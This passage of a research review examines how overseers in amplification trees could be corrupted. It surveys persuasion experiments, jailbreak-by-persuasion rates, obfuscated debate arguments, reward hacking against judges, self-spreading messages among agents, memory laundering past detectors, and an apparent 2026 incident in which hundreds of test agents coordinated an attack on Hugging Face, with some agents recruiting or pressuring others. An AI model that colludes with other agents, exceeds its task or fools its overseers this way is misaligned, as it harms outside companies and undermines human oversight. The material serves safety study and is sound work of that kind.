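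When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. This fading is reassuring about voters, but it gives a tree little protection, because a node answers soon after it reads an argument, when the effect is near its strongest. A fresh copy that reads the same argument has had no time to recover from it either.

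In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. People who talked to the AI gave an average of 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

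#### How far this is from corrupting an overseer

Changing someone's mind doesn't necessarily corrupt them. The policies were matters of opinion, and a person who hears 37 claims, most of them true, may end up with a better-founded view. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one experiment in which conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and another in which AI persuaded people to believe them. None of the four experiments tested whether people would disown their new opinions given more time and information. If someone's opinion drifts back after ten months, they may have reconsidered it or just forgotten what they had heard.

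The participants also differed from a careful overseer. They were volunteers earning about £12 an hour, and most had no particular reason to get the answer right. An overseer would know that some messages might be manipulative, and could ask other copies of itself to look up each claim. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). However, this lead is a difference between persuaders, so it doesn't measure how well the more knowledgeable people resisted either kind.

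Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of people. The 48% is not an estimate of q, the chance that a bad answer misleads a parent in the earlier numerical model, because neither side of a policy question was wrong and some people change their answers without hearing any argument. But if careful overseers accepted false conclusions even a quarter as often, q would be 0.12, which is slightly too high to safely deepen a tree with ten children per node. An experiment on whether trained overseers accept false conclusions would therefore be much more informative than another on public opinion.

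### A learned copy of a safety overseer

To see what a model inherits from the person it imitates, we need an experiment in which the model learns from that person's judgements and then has to act on them under pressure. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) ran an early one, described in *Trial without Error*. They wanted a program to learn Atari games by trial and error without ever causing a catastrophe. Nothing that happens in an Atari game does real harm, so they chose certain events to count as catastrophes. In *Road Runner*, where the player is a bird chased by a coyote, the catastrophe was dying on the first level.

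A human overseer watched the program for the first four and a half hours and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. A small neural network, called the Blocker, learned to predict which actions the human would block. It then replaced the human while the program kept playing at full speed. The researchers set the Blocker to block an action even when the predicted chance that the human would block it was fairly low.

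In *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, where the researchers had chosen catastrophes that were easy to recognise, the Blocker prevented all of them. In *Pong*, it even stopped a program that they had previously trained to seek out the catastrophe. *Road Runner* was harder, but the final version of the Blocker reduced the program's deaths from about one every 200 frames with no oversight to about one every 10,000.

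An earlier version had failed much more badly, for two reasons. One was that the program could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level, where points come more easily than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual ways of doing this. But after 16 million frames, the program learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The Blocker had presumably been trained on too few images like that, and it failed to prevent these deaths. The death rate climbed almost to the level of a program with no oversight.

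A person watching the screen would have seen the coyote coming, so the imitation seems to have added this failure rather than inherited it from people. The program found it by trial and error, without intent to deceive, which is how Dai expected training to find flaws in an overseer's judgement.

The other reason was human error. When Saunders and colleagues rechecked the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, they found that the overseer had mislabelled some of them. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the network, and deaths fell from about one in 500 frames to one in 10,000. The network had inherited these mistakes directly from the overseer's labels.

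Copying may even have made the mistakes worse. An overseer who misses one dangerous frame through inattention will probably catch the next one like it. A network that learns from the missed frame may let similar frames through every time. If it does, all its copies will too, so voting can't remove the mistake as it could have removed an occasional lapse. However, 20 minutes of work brought a twentyfold improvement, so some inherited failures take little work to fix once somebody looks for them. We can't say how many of the earlier deaths came from each cause, since the corrected labels may also have helped the network recognise danger in the corner.

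Some deaths remained after the correction. The bird could die in many ways, the program kept searching for new ones, and the training examples didn't cover them all. More examples would have helped, but they take a long time to collect if catastrophes are rare. Saunders and colleagues estimated that if the program in *Pong* had already learned to avoid the catastrophe, and came close only once in 100,000 frames, a person would have needed about 110 days to collect the 120 examples used in training. Corrupting arguments may well be rarer than that, and they are harder to label than video game frames.

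### Persuading language models

Language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up human responses to social pressure. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tried standard persuasion techniques on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. One of the researchers, the psychologist Robert Cialdini, had described these techniques in a well-known book about influence. In 28,000 conversations, the techniques raised the model's compliance with objectionable requests from about 33% to 72%.

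The same group repeated the test on newer models that reason before they answer. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help in making regulated drugs. They paired each persuasive message with a control message of similar length and tone that didn't use the persuasion technique. Across 126,000 conversations, the models complied 35.3% of the time with the control messages and 51.3% of the time with the persuasive ones.

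| Principle | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (agreeing to something milder first) | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof (others do it) | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity (time or supply is running out) | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity (returning a favour) | 24% | 31% |

All seven techniques had an effect when the researchers pooled the results from the three models. Each technique also raised compliance in every model, and 19 of these 21 increases were statistically significant. The models come from three different companies, so replacing some copies of one model with copies of another would give only limited protection against this weakness.

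The overall rates don't measure how often these models help with dangerous requests in general, because the researchers chose drugs that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. Each technique's effect also varied a lot with its wording, so the researchers warn against using the results to rank the techniques. The increase was 16 points, compared with almost 40 in the earlier study. Newer models are probably harder to sway, as Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's journal, concluded from this difference, but the two studies also used different requests, and the earlier one included an easier request for an insult.

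The newer models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a user was trying to flatter them. People also resist a technique better once they recognise it. But reasoning didn't remove the effect, which counts against Christiano's hope that a copy will reject an unreasonable argument when it reviews its evaluation of the argument.

### Whether the models inherited the weakness

A language model has no family to be loyal to and no favours to repay, so it must have learned these responses in training. Meincke and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. First, human writing is full of people who defer to experts, keep their word and favour their own group, and a model that learns to predict such writing learns these patterns too. Second, developers train the model further on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer polite and cooperative answers. Only the first is imitation, so a model trained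 purely to copy an overseer would not be trained on ratings.

Some of the effect may not be inherited from people. Commitment raised compliance more than any other technique. People who have agreed to a small request often agree to a larger one because they want to be consistent. But a model trained to predict text tends to continue as it began, so after giving one helpful answer it might give another even if the people who wrote its training data had no wish to be consistent. An added failure can therefore look just like an inherited one. To tell them apart, researchers would have to give people the same pairs of messages and see whether the same techniques work equally well.

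The most important test for a tree would compare one overseer with a copy of that overseer. Suppose a researcher writes 100 deceptive letters unlike any in the copy's training data, and that 30 fool the overseer and 40 fool the copy. If the two sets were unrelated, we would expect about 12 letters to fool both. If 25 do, the copy has inherited 25 of the overseer's 30 weaknesses and added 15 of its own. Such an experiment would measure inheritance directly instead of predicting it from arguments. The researcher would also have to test the overseer twice, because people don't always make the same mistake the second time.

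Chat models can't stand in for such a copy, because they learn from the writing of millions of people, most of whom were not being especially careful, while a tree would copy one overseer whom developers had chosen and briefed. Developers also taught the models to refuse certain requests only after the models had learned to predict text. The failure that Meincke and colleagues measured may therefore come from persuasion undoing a thin layer of later training, instead of from a flaw in human judgement. A model trained only to predict text would not have been taught to refuse those requests.

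Later training can also remove weaknesses. If developers train a chat model to recognise flattery, it may resist flattery better than the people it learned from. That would not show that a faithful copy of a person is safe, so chat models are poor evidence about HCH. They are better evidence about Christiano's actual plan, which also combines imitation with rewards, though the rewards do not come from individual raters.

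## Experiments with people who see only part of a task

A node in a tree works on part of a question and may never see the whole question. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, gave people this kind of work in 2018 and 2019 to test factored cognition, the idea that people can solve a hard problem by splitting it into pieces that each make sense without the rest. Ought mainly wanted to learn whether groups could solve problems this way, and only its later trials included anyone who tried to mislead them.

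### Ten minutes each

In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe a trial in autumn 2018 in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles. Each player had ten minutes with a puzzle, then passed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen them. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The players spent a total of 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four.

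That poor result doesn't show that splitting the work was the problem. Only 25 of the puzzles had chains of more than five people, and some players couldn't have solved their puzzle alone either. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spending the whole ten minutes reading. They made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

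Nobody planted errors in the relay, but one accidental error lasted until the end of the longest chain, in which 41 players worked on one puzzle. The mistake was in a single line of code, and the program was too large for anyone to find it in ten minutes. Adding reviewers didn't help much, because each of them also had only ten minutes.

In a progress update, Ought (2018) also describes testing real trees in seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. Participants mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It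 also found that the time limit made people frantic, and it became more optimistic about limiting how much text each person could read and write.

### A judge, an honest expert and a malicious one

In 2019 Ought switched from asking groups to produce answers to asking them to judge answers. A typical question was what the author of a music review thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, so never the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One answered honestly, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a plausible wrong answer. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each went to a new judge, who chose between two expert answers in the same way.

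More than 60 people together put in over 150 hours a week on these trials. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives no success rate and says the method had not yet proved reliable. In one extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought had expected good ways of questioning the experts to emerge as people played, but they didn't. Even skilled judges made careless mistakes, so Ought planned to give each piece of work to several people and have them vote.

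This trial was the closest of Ought's to an attack on a tree, because an intelligent opponent chose the misleading text. However, the judges knew that one of the two experts was lying, while a node that reads the contractor's report on the transit designs has no such warning.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought simplified the task further in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An Ought employee read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The employee then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims and short quotations. A colleague added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step of the argument, in a few hundred characters, and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged every step, and the group accepted a claim only if every step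 looked sound.

Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 such arguments, though it reported neither the number of judges nor a time limit. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two layers of argument, the group accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, to keep false acceptances low. With other reasonable cut-offs, the group accepted nine false claims, rejected 12 true ones and was right less than 60% of the time.

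In eight of those nine false acceptances, judges overlooked that part of the claim had no evidence. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, since one was a college graduate, but no short quotation made this clear. Every quotation was genuine and harmless, and the judges went wrong partly because they couldn't see the surrounding text. Christiano's defence assumes that small pieces are safer than the whole, which may be true of stirring rhetoric but is clearly not true of selective quotation.

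Judges who accept an argument only if every step passes will also reject sound arguments more often as the arguments get longer. If they approve a sound step 90% of the time, they approve a sound four-step argument 66% of the time and a sound 100-step argument about 0.003% of the time. More lenient judges would reject fewer sound steps but let more bad ones through.

Ought concluded that the method could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but was brittle because judges disagreed so much. Two layers did not clearly work better than one. According to *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*, the organisation ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to building a forecasting tool.

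### A flaw that nobody can locate

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments in which people debated physics questions. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. The debaters split their arguments into smaller claims until they reached one that the judge could decide. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that the honest debater couldn't find, even though both knew the conclusion was false. They call this an obfuscated argument. Better judges would not have solved this problem.

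Suppose the contractor wants to prove that design A is cheaper, which is false, and offers two steps:

1. The ground along the river is rock.
2. If the ground along the river is rock, design A is cheaper.

Together these steps prove the conclusion. In the logician's sense, step 2 is false only if the ground is rock and design A is not cheaper. Exactly one step is then false, which is step 2 if the ground is rock and step 1 otherwise. If nobody has drilled and rock is as likely as not, each step has a 50% chance of being true.

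The contractor can support each step with two more, using other facts that nobody knows. That makes four steps, one of them false, so each is 75% likely to be true. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 steps, each 99.9% likely to be true. A node that checks one of them perfectly has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the flaw. Even 500 perfect checks of randomly chosen steps would miss it about half the time.

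An honest opponent may know from the cost of similar projects that design A isn't cheaper. But when the judge asks which step is wrong, the opponent can only reply that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which sounds like a quibble. A dishonest opponent can make the same objection to a sound argument with 1,024 steps. Checking a few steps is unlikely to show the judge which argument is sound, because almost every step in the flawed one is also correct.

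Arithmetic provides a stricter example. A computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number isn't prime, even when finding its factors is far beyond any computer. A dishonest debater can still argue that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claiming that none of the ranges contains a factor. Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, because factoring is known to be hard. They saw no similar warning sign in the physics arguments. Honest arguments were long too. Two of them had reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater at the bottom of an argument, judges often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. They published examples instead of win rates, so we don't know how often the trick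 works.

A tree whose nodes check only local steps can have the same problem. Even if no node is corrupted or careless, a thousand copies can each correctly report that their step is very probably true while the root accepts a false conclusion. Voting doesn't help, because the copies aren't making mistakes. Using smaller steps makes the flaw harder to find, because there are more steps to search. A reply under the post describes the equivalent for amplification as splitting a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. Nobody can always tell such a tree from a good one without unpacking all of it.

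### Making the prover find the error

The main theoretical answer is to stop requiring the honest side to locate the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator says how probable it is.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's figure is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
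3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. The prover gains if these bear out what it said about the earlier figure.
4. The prover picks a subclaim to pursue, and the process repeats from step 2 with the estimator's figure for that subclaim.
5. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's figures.

Suppose one of the ten steps in the contractor's argument is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator assigns each step a 90% probability of being true and also states that exactly one is false, so the conclusion fails. To gain an advantage, the prover would have to pick a step and predict whether its estimate is too high or too low, which it can't do because it can't locate the flaw either.

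The proof assumes that an honest prover can answer every question it raises and that its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is fairly small. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In an argument with 1,024 steps that must all hold, ρ is 1,024, and a doubt of 0.1% about each step can be enough to overturn the conclusion.

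Let V be the prover's payoff, d the depth of the debate and η a small margin. An honest prover with a stable argument can expect, on nearly all questions,

V ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1).

Against any prover, stable or not, there is an estimator that holds the average payoff to

V ≤ (share of correct answers)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

A prover that is right 60% of the time therefore earns at most 60% of the reward guaranteed to an honest prover, plus η. Training that rewards the prover should then favour correct answers. However, provers lose when their arguments are sound but fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because people should distrust an argument that depends on many imprecise judgements all being exactly right.

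The payoffs can be tiny. If ρ is 4 and d is 5, the honest prover is guaranteed only 1/4,096, and η must be even smaller. The computation the estimator needs grows with q2^(3q)/η², where q is the number of subclaims at each split, so going from two subclaims to ten multiplies it by about 84 million. The theory is also quite new, and three of the current paper's authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

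The proof has two larger gaps when someone might manipulate the overseer. It treats the human judgement in the last round as the truth, so it gives no guarantee if the last claim corrupts the judge. Its limit on dishonest provers also holds only on average over a range of questions, whereas an attacker picks the question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also describes the average-case guarantee as a limitation and proposes simpler rules, though these still work only for sufficiently stable problems.

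### Tests with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe the first full trial of prover-estimator debate. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on questions with checkable answers about long texts. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but the incentives still went wrong, as the title indicates. A theorem about the best possible estimator doesn't guarantee that training will produce one.

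Other recent experiments use ordinary debate with a model as the judge. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that when a model trained directly on a judge's marks for mathematics, the marks kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell. The model had learned to get high marks for wrong answers, as Wei Dai predicted would happen with overseers. Training through debate reduced this reward hacking.

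*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* used selection instead of training, generating several candidates and keeping the one that did best in debate. Choosing the best of ten raised accuracy by 20–40% on programming, puzzles and formal proofs. In some settings, it also selected answers that fooled the judge, and the post reports that more rounds of debate helped in those settings. *When does debate help a weak judge?* found no benefit from rebuttals, but its critic was free to agree with the proposer. Extra rounds may matter mainly when something is searching for the judge's mistakes.

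Splitting work into steps can also improve accuracy without preventing errors from accumulating. In an early test on GPT-3, EleutherAI's *factored cognition* compared direct answers to arithmetic problems with answers worked out in steps. When it worked in steps, GPT-3 got 66% of the simplest expressions right, 39% of those with two levels of brackets and 17% of those with three. When it answered directly, it got 15%, 4% and 2% right.

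Human judges seem to have trouble when they depend on one source. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier trials, people who questioned a single adviser often judged wrongly because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. They did better when two debaters argued opposite sides. A parent node that gets each answer from one child is in a similar position to the people with a single adviser.

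### An experiment on restricted views

None of these trials shows whether restricted views protect a tree from corruption. The participants met wrong answers, selective quotations and obscure arguments, but nothing strong enough to make them stop trying to help. The trees were also small. Ought's two-layer film arguments averaged about four steps, and its two-month tree contained 42 subquestions. Judging by its title, *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (2026) claims such a protective effect for language models, but that wouldn't show whether the same is true for people.

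Christiano wrote in 2016 that it would be very easy to try meta-execution with people, and that experiments could address the claims in dispute. He also expected that it would be hard to tell whether the method made a group more secure. A suitable experiment would need questions with known answers, such as which of two past transit projects cost less, and a document of several pages about each. Paid attackers would write a second version of each document to push readers towards the wrong answer. Three groups would then work on the questions:

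| Group | Splits the question | What each person may read |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve people who vote | No | The whole document |
| Tree of twelve, open view | Yes | The whole document |
| Tree of twelve, restricted view | Yes | 400 characters |

The two trees differ only in what people may read, so comparing them separates the effect of the restriction from the effect of splitting the question. The attackers must know which group they face and be able to practise against it. Otherwise the restricted tree might look safe only because nobody had learned how to attack it, for instance by planting misleading quotations.

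Each group also has to answer questions with honest documents. Suppose the open tree is right 90% of the time with honest documents and 60% with misleading ones, while the restricted tree scores 80% and 70%. The misleading documents then lower the open tree's accuracy by 30 points and the restricted tree's by 10, so the restriction has made the group harder to mislead but somewhat less competent. If the restricted tree scored 50% on both, its accuracy wouldn't drop, but only because the group was guessing.

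Reliably distinguishing 60% accuracy from 70% would require each tree to answer about 360 questions with misleading documents. If twelve people spend half an hour each on a question, that takes about 2,200 hours per tree, or three to four months at the rate Ought's participants worked in 2019. Accuracy doesn't measure how hard the attackers had to search, so the experimenters should also count how many drafts an attacker tries before one fools a fresh group.

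Both trees would look safer with twelve different people than with copies of one person, because an argument that fools one person may not fool another. The experimenters could correct for this by first testing people individually, then building each tree from people who all fell for the same kind of argument, such as the very detailed forecast.

Even then, the experiment would measure mistakes and not a change of loyalty, which nobody should try to induce in volunteers by real manipulation. Volunteers could instead act it out, agreeing beforehand that anyone who reads a certain phrase must secretly start working for the contractor and will get a bonus if the group chooses design A. The attackers would try to get the phrase in front of as many people as possible, and the experimenters could count how often a converted participant passes it on and how often the person at the root reads it.

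## Groups of language models: measured spread and one real incident

Researchers have used language models to measure how often a converted member of a group converts the next one, which is roughly what those volunteers would act out. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread because whoever adopts them passes them on. They tested AI agents, which are language models that can send messages, edit files and run programs.

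### A chain of meetings

In one experiment, agents met in pairs. Each agent had its own computer, and the researchers wiped its conversation after every meeting, so it kept only what it had written to its files. One file held the agent's standing instructions, which it saw automatically when it started up and could rewrite. The first agent started with a self-spreading message in that file and met several agents that had never seen the message. Another language model then read the conversations and the changed files, and counted an agent as infected if its files reflected the message and would probably lead it to spread the message at the next meeting. The newly infected agents then met agents that had not yet seen the message, and some of these chains ran for ten rounds.

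Four of the messages asked for an action, ranging from saving a line of advertising to deleting a user's files. The results for these messages, averaged over the rounds, depended on where the carrier had stored the message:

| Carrier | Next agent infected | Carrier didn't pass it on | Next agent didn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, message in its standing instructions | 55% | 23% | 22% |
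| Later agent, message in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

About 88% of the later carriers had put the message in their standing instructions, so overall a later carrier infected the next agent about half the time. At that rate, a message keeps spreading if each carrier meets more than two fresh agents. The rate dropped slightly in the second round and then stayed almost constant.

Most of the drop came from carriers that forgot or ignored the message. When a later carrier with the message in its instructions mentioned it, the next agent adopted it 71% of the time, compared with 62% for the first agent. The message therefore didn't become less convincing as it passed between agents.

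A rate of one half is well above one in ten, the rate at which adding levels to a tree with ten children per node becomes dangerous in the earlier numerical model. But the researchers had looked for messages that spread unusually well, so the rate applies to those messages and not to the average bad answer. It also comes from conversations of ten turns or more, whereas a node in a tree usually gets one reply to each question.

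### What survives retelling

Other messages carried a belief, such as that one country should dominate the world or that AI systems deserve moral consideration. For these, the researchers separately measured whether an agent would pass on a message, whatever its content, and whether it still held the original belief, which they tested by asking it questions.

Some messages kept their content for ten rounds, while others spread just as well but their content faded. A message about American dominance turned into one about the importance of the computer system the agents ran on. A message about the rights of AI systems lost its position on rights and became a promise to treat the next agent as real. Papadopoulos and colleagues say this happened because agents mixed the message with their existing instructions and because each agent retold it in its own words, which tended to move it towards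 something agents found easier to accept.

Content lasted best when agents copied text word for word. Nodes in a tree ordinarily paraphrase the answers they receive, so a specific doctrine would probably lose its details on the way up, while a mood or a way of framing the question could survive. That fits Steiner's expectation about attractors. In meta-execution, though, a node can forward the contractor's argument without opening it, so the next reader would see the original wording.

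Many of the messages also dwelt on consciousness, continuity and "resonance", whatever belief they carried. Similar themes appear when two copies of a model talk to each other at length. These themes helped the messages spread somewhat, although messages without them could spread too. If Steiner is right that lasting patterns exaggerate the nature of whoever repeats them, these themes exaggerate a language model's habits. A tree of human copies would exaggerate different habits, and we can't tell from this experiment what they would be.

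### Which agents resisted

In a second experiment, six agents shared a programming project. One of them held a belief and could only send direct messages. When it could write to all the others, a harmless belief, such as a deep love of whales, spread through teams of different models. Harmful beliefs spread less. Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted the harmless ones but not a belief in the supremacy of AI over people, while Gemini 3 Flash adopted both. The researchers also saw no harmful belief spread among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 in the chain of meetings.

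When the carrier could reach only one colleague, who could reach the rest, far fewer agents took up the belief. Most messages didn't get past that colleague. This is mildly encouraging for trees, where one parent after another must accept a message from deep down for it to move up. But the researchers had chosen these messages for teams in which everyone could talk to everyone. In the chain of meetings, they found messages that passed from agent to agent quite reliably.

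Susceptibility varied a lot between models, and ability didn't predict it well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the messages completely. Even when the researchers put a message in its own instructions, it deleted the message and warned the agent it met. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action messages as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The agents' surroundings also affected how messages spread. Agents with no task and no defined character caught messages most easily. Agents with programming work spread them less, mainly because the work distracted them and they forgot. Agents were also warier when they believed they were on a social network. The researchers built a small social network to test this, and messages that relied on persuasion alone failed to spread there. They also searched the posts on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts at self-spreading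 messages, but none were very successful.

The most effective protection was a short paragraph in an agent's instructions warning about self-spreading patterns of thought. It made agents almost immune, even after the researchers searched for new messages that would get past it. Warned agents often persuaded the agent carrying a message to delete it from its files.

Developers could give an overseer the same warning with very little effort, and every copy would retain it. However, these messages contained open requests to pass them on, which makes them easy to recognise after a warning. A warned node would have much less to detect in an argument for design A that never mentions spreading, and nothing to detect in a gloomy framing of design B.

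The agents in these experiments also differ from human copies in ways that make it hard to apply the infection rates to HCH. They were models that developers had trained with rewards, partly to refuse harmful requests, and most of them started with no task except talking to a stranger. The most important difference is that they could rewrite their own standing instructions, and the table shows how much the spread depended on that. A node in HCH has no file of standing instructions. Each new copy starts with the overseer's own memories, so a message can reach it only through a question, an answer or a document.

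### Spread that a filter may miss

An agent that keeps a memory can also pass a problem to its later self. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Goyal and colleagues describe what they call memory laundering. An agent summarizes a hostile conversation, and the summary keeps the hostile framing, but standard detectors no longer flag it as toxic. That framing then influences what the agent writes next.

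A filter in the city's tree would have the same difficulty. It might catch the contractor's argument on page forty but miss a node's bland summary of it, even if the summary still presents design A as the obvious choice. Filters therefore need to check messages between nodes as well as documents from outside, and they may be worse at checking the messages.

*Thought Virus* (2026) describes a bias that passes down a one-way chain of agents through "subliminal" prompting instead of explicit malicious instructions. This weakness may be an added one rather than one inherited from humans, because the prompting exploits how a model responds to text, and there is no reason yet to think that a person reading the same text would pick up the bias.

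### Faulty members in chains, flat groups and hierarchies

A member can also damage a group by doing its job badly. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues put one faulty agent at a time into six existing systems of two to five agents. Without the other agents knowing, they either rewrote the agent's role so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages. The groups wrote programs, solved trick arithmetic problems, translated sentences and judged which of two texts was better.

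| Shape | How agents communicate | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each passes its work to the next | 23.7% |
| Flat group | All talk to one another | 10.5% |
| Hierarchy | One agent stands above others, who may also talk among themselves | 5.5% |

The advantage of hierarchies over flat groups is less certain than the table suggests. In their conclusion, Huang and colleagues give different figures for hierarchies, a fall of 12.1% with one method of introducing mistakes and 9.2% with the other. The average of these is slightly larger than the fall for flat groups. However, they report the same ranking for both methods and both models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and chains do clearly worst on either set of figures.

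The researchers formally define a hierarchy as a tree with a single root, in which every other agent has exactly one agent above it. An amplification tree fits that definition. But the researchers think hierarchies did well because the agent at the top saw several answers to the same subtask. In one hierarchy, for example, two debaters worked on the same problem and a judge compared the results.

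In the transit example, only one copy estimates the construction cost, so its parent has no second estimate to compare it with. Along that path the tree behaves more like a chain. It gets the protection of a hierarchy only if several copies answer each question, as in reliability amplification, and don't all make the same mistake.

The faulty agent's role may matter as well. In two of the systems, the researchers compared a faulty programmer with a faulty agent that gave the instructions. The groups solved 29.3% and 26.8% of the problems when the programmer was faulty, and 25.3% and 22.0% when the instructing agent was faulty. We would expect this pattern, since a worker has little reason to question its instructions, but each difference amounts to only seven or eight problems out of 164.

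#### What checking recovered

The researchers then tried two kinds of checking. They told every agent that it could challenge what others sent it, or they added an inspector that read and corrected every message. In a chain of three agents writing programs, the share of problems solved changed as follows:

| | No checking | Agents may challenge | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
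| Faulty agent | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Mistakes inserted | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

With a faulty agent, the two methods together recovered 96.4% of the lost performance. Allowing agents to object recovered more than 80% on its own, which suggests that they could often have caught the mistakes but left the checking to others. All the agents ran on the same model, so each could do at least part of the others' work. Copies of an overseer would have the same advantage, and instructing them to object would add only the time spent on objections.

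But the experiment had only one faulty agent, and the inspector was sound, so it measured how well groups recover from independent failures, not shared ones. The researchers did find a small example of a shared failure. When a wrong line of code carried a comment saying the bug was already fixed, all six systems could accept the code, but the agents found the mistake once the comment was removed.

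The tasks where checking worked were also ones where mistakes are fairly easy to demonstrate. The researchers note that in subjective tasks, other agents often overlooked errors because there was no strict standard of correctness. There is no strict standard either for deciding how much money better service in the outer districts is worth. The inspector could also read whole messages, which a tree with restricted views would not allow.

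Both models are now old, and newer ones may catch more mistakes or make subtler ones. The faulty agents also didn't try to persuade the others, so these results don't show how far a persuasive argument would spread.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI influenced one another on a large scale, though each was meant to work alone. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. The agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there within a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two of the investigators work for METR,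 which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. This leaves open whether 700 copies joined because other copies drew them in or because each would have done the same on its own.

#### Evidence that behaviour spread

The timing is the best evidence that the agents influenced one another. While one agent was still looking for a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, about 20% of the agents active on the board were taking part in the attack. After it succeeded and a second agent posted a working copy of the method, the share rose quickly to over 90% of the 533 agents active in that period. Hundreds of them dropped other projects to join. An unchanging disposition can't explain why participation jumped at that moment.

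Agents also took orders from other agents. One acted as a coordinator and, while it was running, sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. The agents it chose often passed part of the work on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments that led back to this coordinator. The sample was small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to about 50%. Other agents acted as recruiters. To help the others, they pressed agents with little computing budget left to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own chances on the test.

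Some of this influence resembles what happens between nodes. The agent that had started the board later handed its notes to the agent that would become the coordinator, which had the same task and a larger budget. The coordinator noted that its predecessor had already inspected one piece of code, and concluded that it didn't need to check that code again. An error can pass from one copy to the next this way without any persuasion.

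#### Evidence of a common disposition

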